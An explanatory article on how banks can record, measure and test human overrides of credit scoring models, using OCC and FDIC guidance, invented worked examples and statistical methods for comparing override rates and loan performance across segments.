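# Using human overrides of credit models to improve the models and lending policy in banks

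## What an override is and why it says something about the model

Credit scoring uses a statistical model to rank loan applicants by how likely they are to repay. Lenders have had such models since the 1940s. By 1997, when the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the US agency that supervises national banks, issued its bulletin *Credit Scoring Models*, banks were using them for every form of consumer credit. A bank normally sets a cutoff score, and its strategy is to approve applicants who score at or above it. An override is a final decision, made by a person or under a special rule, that differs from the result of applying the cutoff to the applicant's score.

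Banks monitor overrides partly to enforce discipline, since a scoring system that staff ignore is not worth paying for, but they can also learn from them. A loan officer who approves an applicant the model would have rejected may know something about that person that wasn't in the model's data. If many officers override the model for the same reason, that reason may suggest a way to improve the model or the bank's lending policy. But the officers may also be wrong, or trying to meet a sales target, and a monthly count of overrides doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

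### From application to decision

Suppose a woman applies for a credit card. The bank takes her application form and orders her file from a credit bureau, a company that records how people have handled their debts. A scoring model turns selected items from the form and the file into a number. These items usually include missed payments and how recent they were, her current debt, how long she has used credit, and any recent applications elsewhere. The model's developers chose and weighted the items by comparing past borrowers who turned out well with those who turned out badly. According to the OCC's *Credit Card Lending*, a handbook for bank examiners, turning out badly usually means falling more than 60 or 90 days behind on payments, and the model forecasts six months to two years ahead.

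The score only ranks her against other applicants. To get a probability of default, which is the estimated chance that she fails to repay within a set period, analysts look at how earlier borrowers with her score behaved. In an example from the OCC's 1997 bulletin, a score of 200 corresponds to sixty good accounts for every bad one, or a default rate of about 1.6 percent. Managers then make a business decision about whether to lend at that rate, weighing the revenue from approving more people against the cost of the extra bad accounts, according to *Scoring and Modeling* (2007) from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises banks. In the simplest case, a bank breaks even at a score of 200 if one bad account loses as much as sixty good ones earn.

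The cutoff can therefore be wrong even when the model is fine. In the OCC's illustration, borrowers' behaviour then changed and the odds at 200 fell to thirty to one. A score of 200 now carried about twice the risk, though the model still ranked applicants correctly. An underwriter, the employee who reviews applications by hand, might well respond by overriding the model and declining people who scored 205.

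The OCC notes that most large consumer lenders let the system approve high scores and reject low ones automatically, and send a person only the applications with borderline scores, a range called the referral band. Small banks with few applications tend to treat the score as one input among many, so an underwriter reads every application. Suppose the woman's bank has a referral band from 190 to 210 and she scores 186, so the system declines her. She asks about it at her branch. An officer there sees that she has kept a large savings balance with the bank for years and sends her file to an underwriter, who overrides the decline by approving the card.

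People can also depart from the model before it produces a score, which is harder to see. If the officer had instead entered a higher figure for her income, she might have scored 215 and been approved automatically, and she would not appear in any list of overrides. *Managers versus Machines* (2022), a study of ratings in corporate lending, acknowledges that staff intervene before the model produces its rating and that its data do not show what they did. The international Basel rules on bank capital, quoted in *Bounds for rating override rates* (2012), call for banks to monitor excluded variables and altered inputs as well as overridden ratings.

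### Which departures count

The woman's card is a low-side override, the approval of an applicant who scored below the cutoff. A high-side override is the decline of an applicant who scored above it. According to the FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities*, high-side overrides generally happen because the bank has learned something bad about the applicant. For instance, an applicant might score 240 and then turn out to have lost the job listed on the form. The bank will know within a year or two how a loan made through a low-side override went, but a declined applicant leaves no repayment record, so the bank has no direct way to find out whether a high-side override was a mistake.

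A referral sends an application to an underwriter, who has yet to make a decision. Once the underwriter decides, it is hard to classify the decision as an override or not, because the bank's strategy did not set an outcome for scores in the referral band. Some banks in the 1990s left the whole band out of their override figures. With a band from 190 to 210, they counted only declines above 210 and approvals below 190. The OCC called this inappropriate and recommended using the top of the band, 210, as the cutoff for override analysis. An approval at 200 then counts as a low-side override, which is slightly odd because the bank meant a person to decide that case. But excluding the band discards the applications on which people exercise the most judgement, and a bank needs evidence on marginal applicants to know whether its scorecard works.

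Some overrides are also policy exceptions, but either can occur without the other. The FDIC defines policy exceptions as conditions in approved loans that contravene the bank's lending policies or underwriting guidelines. A mortgage for a larger share of the house's value than policy allows is a policy exception, but approving it is not an override if the borrower scored above the cutoff. If a bank's policy is to decline anyone with a recent bankruptcy, declining such an applicant who scored above the cutoff is a high-side override that complies with policy. The OCC's credit card handbook describes overrides in general as policy exceptions, which fits most low-side overrides but not high-side overrides like this one.

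An overlay adjusts a model's output for a whole group of cases, such as by raising the probability of default for every applicant who works in an industry that has started laying people off. The US Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) lists overlays, along with adjustment and redevelopment, as possible responses to a model that no longer performs as expected. Management makes an overlay once, after concluding that the model is inaccurate for that group, whereas an underwriter makes an override for one applicant and may have no opinion on the model.

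### Policy, information and intuition

In 1997, the OCC sorted overrides into three kinds by the reason behind them, and the FDIC used the same three in its manual ten years later.

Policy overrides follow from special rules for certain kinds of application, like the rule about recent bankruptcy. Nobody judges the individual case, so a thousand such declines carry hardly more information about the model than the single decision to adopt the rule. They do show how often the rule and the score conflict. If people with a recent bankruptcy regularly score above the cutoff, either the model gives bankruptcy too little weight or the rule is too strict, but the bank can't determine which from the number of overrides alone. Some rules have nothing to do with predicting repayment, so overrides made under them are not evidence about the model. For example, a bank leaving a region may decline everyone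 there.

The woman's card was an informational override because of her savings balance. In this kind of override, the officer has a fact that the model lacks or that is too rare in the data for the model to use. The OCC gave nearly the same example, an applicant with large deposits at the bank, and added one with sufficient collateral. Informational overrides are the most useful kind to a model developer because each one suggests a variable to test. They show which facts persuade officers, but not whether those facts predict repayment. Officers look for a savings balance when they want to approve an application that the system declined, and nobody looks up the balances of applicants whose declines no one reviews. Testing whether savings predict repayment requires data on borrowers with and without them.

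Scoring models are good at predicting the probability of default but generally not the size of the loss, as the FDIC points out. Collateral reduces that loss, so an officer who approves a well-secured loan to a low scorer may be right even if the model's estimate of default is also right. Adding collateral to a default model because officers keep citing it could then make no difference to the model's accuracy.

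Intuitive overrides rest on what the OCC called "gut feeling". For example, an underwriter declines a man who scored 230 because his answers on the phone sounded rehearsed. A developer can't use that to improve the model, since there is no named factor to add. The feeling may come from long experience of fraud, from the man's accent, or from very little, and the underwriter may not know which. Loan results can help, but only across many overrides. If the borrowers one underwriter approves on intuition repay better than their scores predicted, year after year, she is noticing something that predicts repayment, but the bank still has to find out what it is.

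This is why the OCC wanted banks to measure the volume and performance of each kind of override. A combined figure could rise because of a new policy rule even if the officers' own judgements had not changed.

### Ratings in corporate lending

For company borrowers, an override is often a matter of degree. *Managers versus Machines* explains that staff usually enter the borrower's data into the bank's own model, which produces a preliminary risk rating. A loan officer reviews that rating along with other information, some of which the model left out, and sets the final rating that the bank uses in its lending decisions. The officer may move the borrower's rating by one or more steps, which bankers call notches.

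A change of notches gives the bank more information than a reversed yes or no. Its size shows whether the disagreement is mild or serious, and the bank can record it even when the loan would have gone ahead anyway. A consumer lender's override figures include only the disagreements that cross the cutoff. In the data behind *Managers versus Machines*, most of the notching was upward. This could mean that either the model or the officers are biased in one direction, but the bank can't tell which from the direction of the changes.

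Large overrides attract suspicion, for instance when a person raises a model's poor rating to a high-quality grade. *Bounds for rating override rates* cautions that an override may be justified even if it seems plainly unjustified at first. The Basel text it quotes explains that mechanical rating procedures generally use only part of the available information, which causes some rating errors. Even a later default would not prove the override wrong, because a few borrowers who deserve good ratings also default. Most institutions therefore monitor the override rate and step in when it passes a preset limit.

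### The 1997 bulletin and the 2011 guidance

The OCC wrote the 1997 bulletin because its examiners had found, over several months, banks that misused scoring models. The problems included excessive overrides, poorly trained staff, and models applied to the wrong products or places. The agency was concerned that too many overrides defeat the purpose of having a scoring model, and it told banks to set maximum override rates. The FDIC said more bluntly in 2007 that a high volume of overrides is equivalent to having no cutoff. It worried about credit losses, and also that a bank has trouble telling how well its scoring system works once staff approve large numbers of applicants below the cutoff.

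Yet in the same passage of the bulletin, the OCC also wanted banks to watch override levels to find out whether their models were missing factors that affected borrowers' behaviour. It asked for reports on overrides by reason and on how they performed, but gave no rule for when the results should count as evidence against the model.

Fourteen years later, the OCC (2011) and the Federal Reserve issued joint guidance that was closer to a rule. It covered model risk management, which is a bank's process for testing and monitoring its models and controlling the harm they can cause. Most bankers call the guidance SR 11-7, its Federal Reserve number; its OCC number is 2011-12. It applied to all types of models, and the agencies assumed that experts will sometimes ignore, alter or reverse the output of nearly any of them. They treated such overrides as an indication that the model has limitations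 or is in some respect not performing as intended. They said a model often needs revision or redevelopment if the rate of overrides is high or if overrides consistently improve performance. The OCC rescinded both the 1997 bulletin and the 2011 guidance in April 2026, through its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026).

The agencies' two signs are separate tests, and the override rate is much the weaker one. A high rate shows that people and the model often disagree, but not who is right. The OCC had already observed in 1997 that the same rate can be excessive at one bank and reasonable at another, depending on the product and on whether the score helps human underwriters decide or drives an automated system. Rates can also rise when a bank moves from human underwriting to scoring, until staff trust the new method. The OCC thought override analysis was useful for showing the strength of an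 automated system, presumably because doubtful staff could see how their own overrides had turned out.

Officers' incentives also distort the override rate. The OCC and the Federal Reserve noted in 2011 that model users tend to challenge the parts of a model that affect their own measured results or pay, and are less likely to challenge an outcome that gives them an advantage. An officer with a volume target will contest declines and let doubtful approvals pass, so a high rate of low-side overrides may reflect the bonus scheme. If the model approves too many applicants, its errors may lead to hardly any overrides, so a low rate is also weak evidence that the model is sound.

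The override rate alone doesn't show whether the model or the loan officers judged applicants better. Suppose two banks each approve 100 of the 1,000 applicants who scored below the cutoff, an override rate of 10 percent. At both banks, 6 percent of borrowers in the score band just above the cutoff go bad. The OCC recommends that band as the comparison for low-side overrides. If 15 of the 100 overrides go bad at one bank, the model was right about those applicants as a group, and the bank should limit its officers' overrides. If only 3 go bad at the other, its officers found applicants who were safer than those just above the cutoff, and the score missed whatever made them safer. The first outcome is probably more common, since the OCC says that loans below the cutoff often perform worse than loans above it.

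The performance test compares the number of bad loans among overrides with the number the score would lead the bank to expect. A single small batch can mislead, because luck alone would produce 3 bad loans where 6 were expected about one time in seven. The 2011 guidance therefore uses the word "consistently", meaning that officers have to beat the score in one batch of loans after another. The test is far easier to apply to low-side overrides than to high-side ones, where the bank made no loan and so has no repayment record to check.

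Passing this test does not always mean that the bank can build a better model. If officers do well because they use a fact already in the bank's systems, such as a savings balance, developers can try adding it to the model. If the useful fact appears in only a handful of files a year, developers will not have enough cases to estimate its weight, and the bank is better off leaving it to the officers.

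## Recording overrides and measuring their rates by segment

To measure how often staff override a model and how well those loans repay, a bank relies on what staff recorded when they decided each application. A signed note in a paper file may satisfy an auditor, but an analyst needs the same facts about every case in a form a computer can count. The log also has to cover every scored application, including those where staff followed the model, so that the analyst can calculate override rates and compare overridden loans with ordinary ones.

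### The fields in the log

The table is an invented log entry for the woman in the previous section, who scored 186 and got her credit card because of her savings.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | Card scorecard for applicants with a long credit history, version 4 |
| Score and cutoff | 186; referral band from 190 to 210 |
| Inputs at the decision | Copies of the application form and bureau file, June 3 |
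| Reason code | Informational: savings held at this bank |
| Supporting evidence | Average balance of $24,000 over 36 months |
| Decision-maker and approver | Branch officer made the request; underwriter approved it |
| Final terms | $2,000 limit at the standard rate |
| Link to repayment | Number of the account she opened on June 10 |

The model version matters because a bank may score one product with several models and replace any of them during the year. The OCC's card handbook gives the example of a lender with seven scorecards for card applicants: one for people with little credit history, three for people with past missed payments, and three for people who have paid on time. If a bank replaces a model in June and the log omits the version, the year's overrides will mix disagreements with the old model and the new one, and developers may try to fix a fault that no longer exists.

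The log should record the cutoff that applied on the day of each decision. If a bank raises its cutoff from 200 to 210 in April, an approval at 205 is routine in March but a low-side override in May. An analyst who applies the current cutoff to the whole year will count both as overrides. The FDIC notes that a bank may also have several cutoffs, each for a different population. Lenders that combine two scores may set a cutoff for each combination, so they need to store both scores and the decision that the strategy prescribed.

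The bank has to keep the inputs as they were when it made the decision, because credit bureau files keep changing. If a developer orders the woman's file again in two years, it will include her new card and how she paid it, and a model built on that file would be predicting repayment partly from the repayment itself. The saved inputs also let the bank recalculate the score. If a clerk's typing error had lowered the woman's score by 30 points, her correct score would have been 216, and the underwriter would have been correcting the data entry rather than disagreeing with the model.

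The reason code shows only that the applicant had savings. To turn savings into a model variable, a developer also needs to know the amount and how long the applicant held it. The supporting evidence provides both. Officers might use the same code for $2,000 deposited last week and $24,000 held for three years, and perhaps only the larger, older balance predicts repayment. A reviewer also needs the evidence to check that the balance existed.

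A branch officer and an underwriter both took part in the woman's override. If the log names only the underwriter, nobody will notice a branch officer who sends up dozens of weak applications, and the underwriter who handles that branch will seem lenient. FICO's blog series *Model Management Best Practices* advises banks to find out why any underwriter overrides frequently. The underwriter may misunderstand the score, think the model has deteriorated, or be using information the model lacks. An analyst also needs to know how many files each person reviewed, because 30 overrides in 40 files is a much higher rate than 30 in 900.

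The log should record both the terms the system proposed and the terms the customer got, because an underwriter with doubts may approve a smaller loan or charge more for it. Otherwise the bank may not see that a group of override loans repaid well because the loans were small. ABA Risk and Compliance's *Five Ways to Manage Exceptions and Overrides for Risk Mitigation* (2023) counts setting terms that differ from the algorithm's as an override. The override rates below exclude changes to the interest rate because they don't reverse a decision to approve or decline.

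The link to repayment connects the application to an account. Some customers are approved and then turn the offer down. Without the link, an analyst can't distinguish them from customers who opened the card and never missed a payment.

The bank also has to leave the override record unchanged afterwards. *Underwriting and Loan Approval Process*, a chapter of the FDIC's 2007 manual on card lending, notes that banks often keep the code for a policy exception on a loan even after the condition behind it has gone. It tells examiners to check whether removing or changing codes makes the tracking less reliable. If staff remove the code from a low-side override once the borrower's score rises above the cutoff, borrowers who did well leave the group, and the remaining overrides would tend to make the officers' judgement look worse than it was.

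### Reason codes, "other" and free text

A model developer needs to know which fact persuaded the officer, so classifying overrides as policy, informational or intuitive is too coarse. FICO recommends that banks give every override a reason code and eliminate vague codes such as "general" and "miscellaneous".

*Risk Rating Model Overrides*, a post by User 810 on a forum hosted by the consultancy Oliver Wyman, gives a more detailed list. User 810 was designing codes for a lender that was merging several banks. The lender's models rated companies, so staff could move a rating up or down. The codes for overriding a probability of default fall into four categories. The first covers recent changes in the company's finances, with separate codes for cash flow, liquidity and other balance-sheet strength, each marked plus or minus. The second covers non-financial facts about the company, such as new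 management or a lawsuit. The third covers events that affect a whole industry or place, such as a fall in demand. Everything else goes under "Other", where the officer has to write an explanation.

The plus and minus signs are a good idea because "cash flow" alone could be a reason to raise or lower a rating. The "Other" category is a weak spot. It covers any financial strength or weakness that the model leaves out, and the author expects staff to use it sparingly, assuming that developers tested a wide variety of variables when building the model. But missing variables are what the bank most wants to learn about from overrides. If ten officers notice that companies whose customers pay late tend to fail, their overrides will all be recorded under "Other", mixed with those for every other factor the model leaves out.

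A large "other" category makes the remaining counts unreliable too. Suppose a bank has 190 overrides, of which officers coded 20 as "new contract" and 60 as "other". New contracts could account for between 20 and 80 of the overrides, or 11 to 42 percent. Leaving out the 60 doesn't help, because officers don't choose "other" at random. Some choose it because no code fits, and those cases are the most likely to involve something new. Others choose it because they are busy and it saves them reading the list.

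Free text has the opposite problem, since it may be detailed but is hard to count. One officer might write "strong deposit relationship", another "good customer, has savings", and a third "known to branch". The first two probably mean the same thing, but the third is too vague to interpret. Software can sort thousands of such notes into groups, but it can't recover facts that the officers left out.

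A bank can require one main reason code for each override, allow a second, and ask for a sentence of explanation. Someone reads the "other" entries every quarter and creates a new code when a reason keeps coming up. The bank should record the date of each change to the list, because otherwise a reason will seem to have started in the month it got its code. It should also avoid adding too many codes. With 60 codes, 190 overrides would average about three per code, which is too few to show a pattern.

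### The two rates and their denominators

The OCC recommended two formulas in 1997 for judging whether a scorecard is reliable, while accepting that managers might find other definitions useful:

High-side override rate = declines above the cutoff ÷ all applicants above the cutoff

Low-side override rate = approvals below the cutoff ÷ all applicants below the cutoff

The FDIC printed the same two formulas in its manual. A bank can still use the formulas, although the OCC has since rescinded its bulletin. They leave out applicants who score exactly at the cutoff, so the bank has to decide how to count them. It is simplest to count them with applicants above the cutoff, since the strategy would approve both.

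Each override rate has its own denominator. If a bank approves 400 of 10,000 applicants below its cutoff and declines 300 of 30,000 above it, for example, its low-side rate is 4 percent and its high-side rate is 1 percent. The FDIC also lists a general override rate, which divides all overrides by all applicants and is 1.75 percent in this example. That rate would fall if more high scorers applied, even if officers treated low scorers the same. Dividing the 400 low-side approvals by all approvals gives 1.3 percent. This figure is useful for judging how much risk the overrides add to the bank's loans, but it is a poor measure of how often people disagree with the model.

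A sample tracking table in the OCC card handbook can confuse readers. For scores from 625 to 649, it shows 60 overrides approved and 350 denied, and gives these as 15 and 85 percent. The percentages are shares of the overrides listed in that score range. The table doesn't show how many people with those scores applied, so readers can't use it to calculate either of the OCC's override rates.

### How the referral band changes the answer

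The choice of boundary has an even larger effect at banks that refer borderline scores to underwriters. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a bank that refers scores from 190 to 210, the band in the OCC's 1997 example. The bank approves 8 of the 400 applicants who score below 190. Underwriters approve 120 of the 200 in the band and decline the other 80. The bank declines 12 of the 400 who score above 210. The applicant counts are invented, and for simplicity nobody scores exactly 210.

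| Treatment of the band | Low-side rate | High-side rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | 8 of 400 (2.0%) | 12 of 400 (3.0%) |
| Use 210 as the cutoff | 128 of 600 (21.3%) | 12 of 400 (3.0%) |
| Use 190 as the cutoff | 8 of 400 (2.0%) | 92 of 600 (15.3%) |

The same decisions produce a low-side rate of either 2 percent or 21 percent. The OCC preferred the second row. Stanley Longhofer, an economist at Wichita State University, argued the opposite in the San Francisco Fed's *Overrides and Second-Review Process* (2003), a collection of short essays on mortgage lending. In his account, mortgage lenders use a scoring model to sort applications into Yes, No and Maybe. Reviewing a Maybe is not an override, because there is no model decision to reverse. He thought the word "override" suited credit cards, where lenders often rely on a score alone and seldom depart from the cutoff.

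Longhofer is right about the word "override", and a 21 percent rate makes routine reviews look like a breakdown of discipline. But the OCC's method has a practical advantage because it uses 210 as the cutoff, so moving the lower edge of the review band doesn't change the override rate. A bank that leaves the band out of its count can lower its rate without changing any decisions by widening the band from 190–210 to 170–210, which removes approvals between 170 and 189 from the count.

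The bank can avoid the choice by reporting the band separately, next to the OCC's figure. Within the band, it is useful to measure how the approval rate changes with the score. If underwriters approve 60 percent of applicants at both 208 and 192, they are ignoring the score or have found other facts that matter more. If the log stores the actual score, the analyst can draw the line anywhere and recalculate.

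### A high rate inside a low total

In the following invented example, a bank has 10,000 applicants below its cutoff in one year, spread over three products.

| Segment | Applicants below cutoff | Approved | Low-side rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit cards | 6,000 | 120 | 2% |
| Car loans | 3,000 | 90 | 3% |
| Small business | 1,000 | 190 | 19% |
| All products | 10,000 | 400 | 4% |

A manager who sees only the overall override rate has little reason to worry. Small business has a 19 percent override rate and accounts for nearly half of all overrides, but the overall rate stays low because the segment supplies only a tenth of the applicants.

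Override rates within small business also differ by region. One region approved 110 of 200 applicants below the cutoff, or 55 percent, while the other regions together approved 80 of 800, or 10 percent. The overall rate of 19 percent averages these two groups and is far from the rate in either. The first region has 2 percent of the bank's low-scoring applicants but more than a quarter of its low-side overrides.

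The override rates give the bank two things to look into, though they don't explain the cause of either. Something is unusual about one region, and small-business staff elsewhere still override several times as often as staff who handle cards or car loans.

Banks can divide applications by more than product and region. The OCC mentions tracking overrides by reason, channel, score band and the analyst who approved the credit. The FDIC's list of segments for underwriting reports includes the marketing channel and the vintage, meaning the period in which the bank made the loans. But each further split leaves fewer applicants in each segment.

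### When a segment has few applicants

Suppose a small-business branch outside the unusual region had 20 applicants below the cutoff last year and approved 3 of them, a rate of 15 percent against 10 percent for the other regions. That rate is accurate for last year, but 20 decisions are weak evidence that the branch tends to override more than others. If its officers approved low scorers at the usual 10 percent rate, chance alone would still produce three or more approvals about one year in three.

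A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. Analysts calculate a 95 percent interval by a method that would capture the underlying rate in 95 percent of repeated trials. The textbook formula, for an observed rate p among n applicants, is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For the unusual region this gives 48 to 62 percent, and for the other regions together 8 to 12 percent. The two ranges are nowhere near each other. For the branch with 3 approvals in 20, the formula gives a range from −1 to 31 percent, and a negative override rate is impossible. The Wilson interval works better for small numbers:

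(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The Wilson interval gives the branch a range of 5 to 36 percent, so the branch may override half as often as the others or more than three times as often. The interval also works for a branch that approved none of its 20 applicants. The textbook formula would give that branch a range of zero width, as if the bank were certain that the branch never overrides, whereas the Wilson interval runs from 0 to 16 percent.

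Both formulas assume that the decisions are independent, but often they aren't. If one officer made all 110 approvals in the unusual region, the bank has learned a lot about that officer but very little about the officer's colleagues.

Waiting for more data is the simplest remedy. The OCC advised banks to match their reporting cycle to the time it takes to make enough loans for a valid analysis, which for a small bank may be 6 to 12 months or longer. It expected large lenders to report quarterly, if not monthly. The drawback of a longer period is that the model, the cutoff and the staff may all change during it.

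Another remedy is to shrink each small segment's rate toward the average, by an amount that depends on how little data the segment has:

adjusted rate = (overrides + k × average rate) ÷ (applicants + k)

In effect, the analyst adds k imaginary applicants to each branch and assumes that officers approved them at the average rate. With an average of 10 percent and k set to 50, the branch with 3 approvals in 20 moves from 15 percent to 11.4 percent. A branch with 30 approvals in 200 has the same raw rate but moves only to 14 percent, because its rate is based on more real applicants. The unusual region would drop from 55 to 46 percent and remain far above the rest.

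The value of k depends on how much the branches' true rates differ. If m is the average rate and v is the variance of the true rates, then k = m(1 − m)/v − 1. The analyst estimates v by subtracting the variance due to chance from the variance of the observed rates. A k of 50 fits branches whose true rates typically lie about 4 percentage points from the average. The average also has to come from similar cases. Shrinking a small-business branch's rate toward the bank's overall 4 percent would bias it, because the overall rate includes credit card decisions.

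Shrinkage can hide a real problem in a tiny branch. A branch that approved 5 of 6 low scorers has a raw rate of 83 percent and an adjusted rate of 18 percent, although a branch with the average rate would get such a result by chance only about once in 18,000 tries. The adjusted rates are best for ranking branches and following trends. When a branch has only six files, someone can check for problems by reading them all.

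### Testing many segments at once

Suppose a bank with 200 branches flags any branch whose override rate is so high that chance would produce it less than one time in twenty. Even if every officer behaved alike, the bank would flag about ten branches in each round of tests. A manager who sees only those ten will probably find an explanation for each, even though their high rates are due to chance.

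The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent standard by the number of tests. With 200 branches, it flags a branch only if chance would produce such a result less than 0.025 percent of the time. This keeps the risk of even one false alarm at or below 5 percent, but it misses many branches that do differ.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. For each branch, the analyst calculates the probability that chance alone would produce an override rate at least as high, then sorts the branches from the lowest probability to the highest. If the bank accepts that, on average, up to a tenth of the branches it flags will be false alarms, the limit is 0.05 percent for the first branch, 0.10 percent for the second, 0.15 percent for the third, and so on up to 10 percent for the last. The analyst finds the last branch whose probability is below its limit, then flags that branch and every branch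 before it. This procedure suits a bank that plans to follow up by reading some files, since a false alarm takes up only an afternoon. If a flagged officer would lose the authority to approve loans, the stricter test is fairer.

The region with 110 approvals passes either test easily, since at a 10 percent rate the bank would expect 20 approvals there, give or take about 4. Most real cases are less clear. Neither correction works if the analyst counts only the tests that end up in the report. Someone who tries products, regions, officers, reason codes and months until a high rate turns up has run hundreds of tests. The OCC recommends that banks set bounds on model performance in advance, for each segment and for the whole portfolio, and take definite action when performance falls outside them. Doing the same for override rates would help.

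In large segments, even trivial differences can be statistically significant. Among 6,000 card applicants a year, a rise in the override rate from 2 to 2.5 percent is more than chance would usually produce, but it amounts to only 30 more approvals. The bank should also decide how large a difference must be to be worth investigating.

### Changes in who applies

The total override rate can rise even when officers haven't changed how they decide. Suppose that next year the invented bank has 5,000 card applicants below the cutoff, 3,000 for car loans and 2,000 for small business loans, and officers override at the same rates as before: 2, 3 and 19 percent. They approve 100, 90 and 380 low scorers, and the total rate rises from 4 to 5.7 percent only because more small businesses applied. To remove this effect, the analyst applies the new year's segment rates to the previous year's applicant numbers.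 The result is 4 percent again, because officers' override rates within each product haven't changed.

The mix of scores within a segment affects its override rate as much. Officers seldom approve someone far below the cutoff, so an advertising campaign that attracts applicants with very low scores will lower the rate. If another 1,000 small businesses applied with very low scores and officers declined them all, the small-business rate would halve to 9.5 percent. The OCC recommended keeping a chronology log, a dated record of events that affect lending. Its card handbook gives cutoff changes, major marketing campaigns and economic shifts as examples. An analyst who sees the override rate drop suddenly can check the log for a campaign that began that month.

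The same issue could explain part of the gap between regions. Suppose that in the other regions, 100 of the 800 small-business applicants scored within 20 points of the cutoff and officers approved 50 of them, while they approved only 30 of the 700 who scored lower. In the unusual region, suppose 150 of the 200 applicants were within 20 points. If officers there had approved applicants in each score band at the same rate as the other regions, they would have approved about 77, but they approved 110. The bank would then have to explain 33 extra approvals, rather than the 90 it would get by applying the other regions' overall rate of 10 percent. An excess of 33 is still far more than chance would produce, but it is a different problem from officers ignoring the model.

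### The 5 and 10 percent rules of thumb

Bankers sometimes ask what override rate is too high, and one of the two numbers that circulate as answers is 10 percent. In 1999, a reader asked Compliance Action, a publication on bank compliance, about a rumour that examiners would look for discrimination at any lender that overrode its scores more often than that. Compliance Action replied that the reader was "more or less right". It said the "word on the street" was that examiners, at least at the OCC, used such a guideline, but that it wasn't in their written procedures and could change at any time.

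The 5 percent figure came from the publication itself, which advised lenders to audit their overrides at 5 percent "or even less" to catch unhealthy trends early, and to look for patterns by branch and by loan officer. It gave no data for either number. The reader had also asked whether it mattered that a lender used the score as only one of several factors, but the reply didn't address that. The OCC's position two years earlier had been that the answer depends on this.

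Neither the OCC's 1997 bulletin nor the FDIC's 2007 chapters on underwriting and scoring contain a numerical limit. The OCC told banks to set their own maximum, and noted that the manual supplied with a purchased model prescribes a reasonable level. So the two thresholds are based on one publication's advice and a rumour about one agency's examiners, both from 1999.

The reply also didn't give the denominator, which greatly changes the rates at the invented banks. A bank with 400 low-side approvals has a rate of 4 percent, 1.75 percent or 1.3 percent, depending on what it divides by. The bank with a referral band is either well under 5 percent or at twice the 10 percent limit. The bank with the unusual region would pass both thresholds with its overall rate of 4 percent, even though officers in that region approved more than half of the low-scoring applicants.

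A fixed percentage can still be a useful reason to investigate, which is how Compliance Action meant its 5 percent. A better trigger would be based on each segment's own history, adjusted for the mix of applicants and allowing for chance. For small-business lending outside the unusual region, the bank might review overrides whenever the yearly rate falls below 8 percent or rises above 12 percent. The lower limit is useful because a very low rate may mean that staff have stopped questioning the model or stopped recording their overrides. The FDIC similarly lists extremely low exception volumes as a possible warning sign, because a policy may be so vague that nothing counts as an exception.

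## Testing whether the overrides were right

The override rates gave the bank reason to examine small-business lending, where officers approved 190 of the 1,000 applicants who scored below the cutoff. To learn whether the officers judged those applicants better than the model did, the bank has to check whether the borrowers repaid. Suppose all 190 took their loans and 11, or 5.8 percent, defaulted within two years. Whether that is a good rate depends on what the bank compares it with.

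### Comparisons for low-side overrides

The table lists four default rates that an analyst might use, with the number of defaults each would imply among 190 loans.

| Comparison | Default rate | Defaults expected in 190 loans |
|---|---|---|
| Model's prediction for these borrowers | 12% | 23 |
| Rate at which a loan breaks even | 8% | 15 |
| Approved applicants just above the cutoff | 7% | 13 |
| Average approved small-business loan | 3% | 6 |

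The model gave each of the 190 businesses a probability of default when the business applied. Those probabilities average 12 percent, which implies about 23 defaults. The analyst should use the stored predictions for these borrowers, because officers mostly approve applicants who just missed the cutoff, and the average predicted probability for everyone below the cutoff would be higher. If 12 percent had been right for this group, chance would have produced 11 or fewer defaults only about one time in 300. So the model overstated the risk of the borrowers the officers chose.

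The model may still have been right about low scorers in general. Suppose the officers declined 190 other applicants with the same scores, 35 of whom would have defaulted if approved. The default rate across all 380 would then be about 12 percent, as the model predicted. The officers would have separated safer businesses from riskier ones with the same scores, and a bank that lowered its cutoff to admit all 380 would lose money.

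Applicants just above the cutoff are the riskiest that the bank's own strategy approves. Suppose the bank made 600 loans to these applicants and 42 defaulted, or 7 percent. The overrides did slightly better, but the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from 5 percentage points better to 3 points worse. The bank can also use the 600 loans to check the model. If the model had predicted that 11 percent would default, defaults would have been well below predictions on both sides of the cutoff, and a strong economy would be a likelier explanation than the officers' judgement.

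The break-even rate shows whether the loans were worth making:

break-even rate = profit on a repaid loan ÷ (profit on a repaid loan + loss on a default)

If the bank earns $2,000 on a repaid loan and loses $23,000 on a default, it breaks even at a default rate of 2,000 ÷ 25,000, or 8 percent. The officers' default rate of 5.8 percent is lower, but its Wilson interval runs from 3 to 10 percent. If the true rate were 8 percent, the bank would see 11 or fewer defaults about one time in six by chance. To rule out 8 percent, it would need about 580 loans with the same 5.8 percent default rate, which is three years of overrides at the current pace. The uncertainty is larger if many of the businesses supply the same factory and could fail together.

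The bank can also add up the profits and losses directly. With loans of equal size, the 179 repaid loans earned $358,000 and the 11 defaults lost $253,000, for a profit of $105,000. If two of the defaults had been on loans three times that size, the extra loss of $92,000 would have cut the profit to $13,000.

Managers most often see overrides compared with the average approved loan, a comparison that unfairly makes the officers look bad. Overrides defaulted at nearly twice the 3 percent average, but that average includes applicants who scored far above the cutoff. Almost any loan near the cutoff is riskier than average, including profitable ones. If a marketing campaign brought in many very safe businesses, the average would fall and the same 11 defaults would look worse.

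These comparisons can disagree. A large group of loans approved by override that defaulted at 10 percent would do better than the model predicted but still lose money. The Federal Reserve and OCC warned in 2011 that any single test of a model is rarely sufficient, and the same is true of comparing overrides with only one benchmark.

### Changed terms and closer monitoring

The model's 12 percent applies to ordinary loans on standard terms. If the officers lent less, asked for guarantors or visited the businesses every month, those precautions could explain the low default rate, even if the officers had no information that the model lacked.

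The final terms in the log allow a rough check of whether smaller loans explain the low defaults. Suppose 120 of the 190 loans were on standard terms and 8 of them defaulted, against 14 expected. The other 70 were smaller than the applicants had requested, and 3 defaulted, against 8 expected. Chance would produce a result as good as the one for the standard loans about one time in 25. That is weaker evidence than the one in 300 for the whole group, but smaller loans can't explain it.

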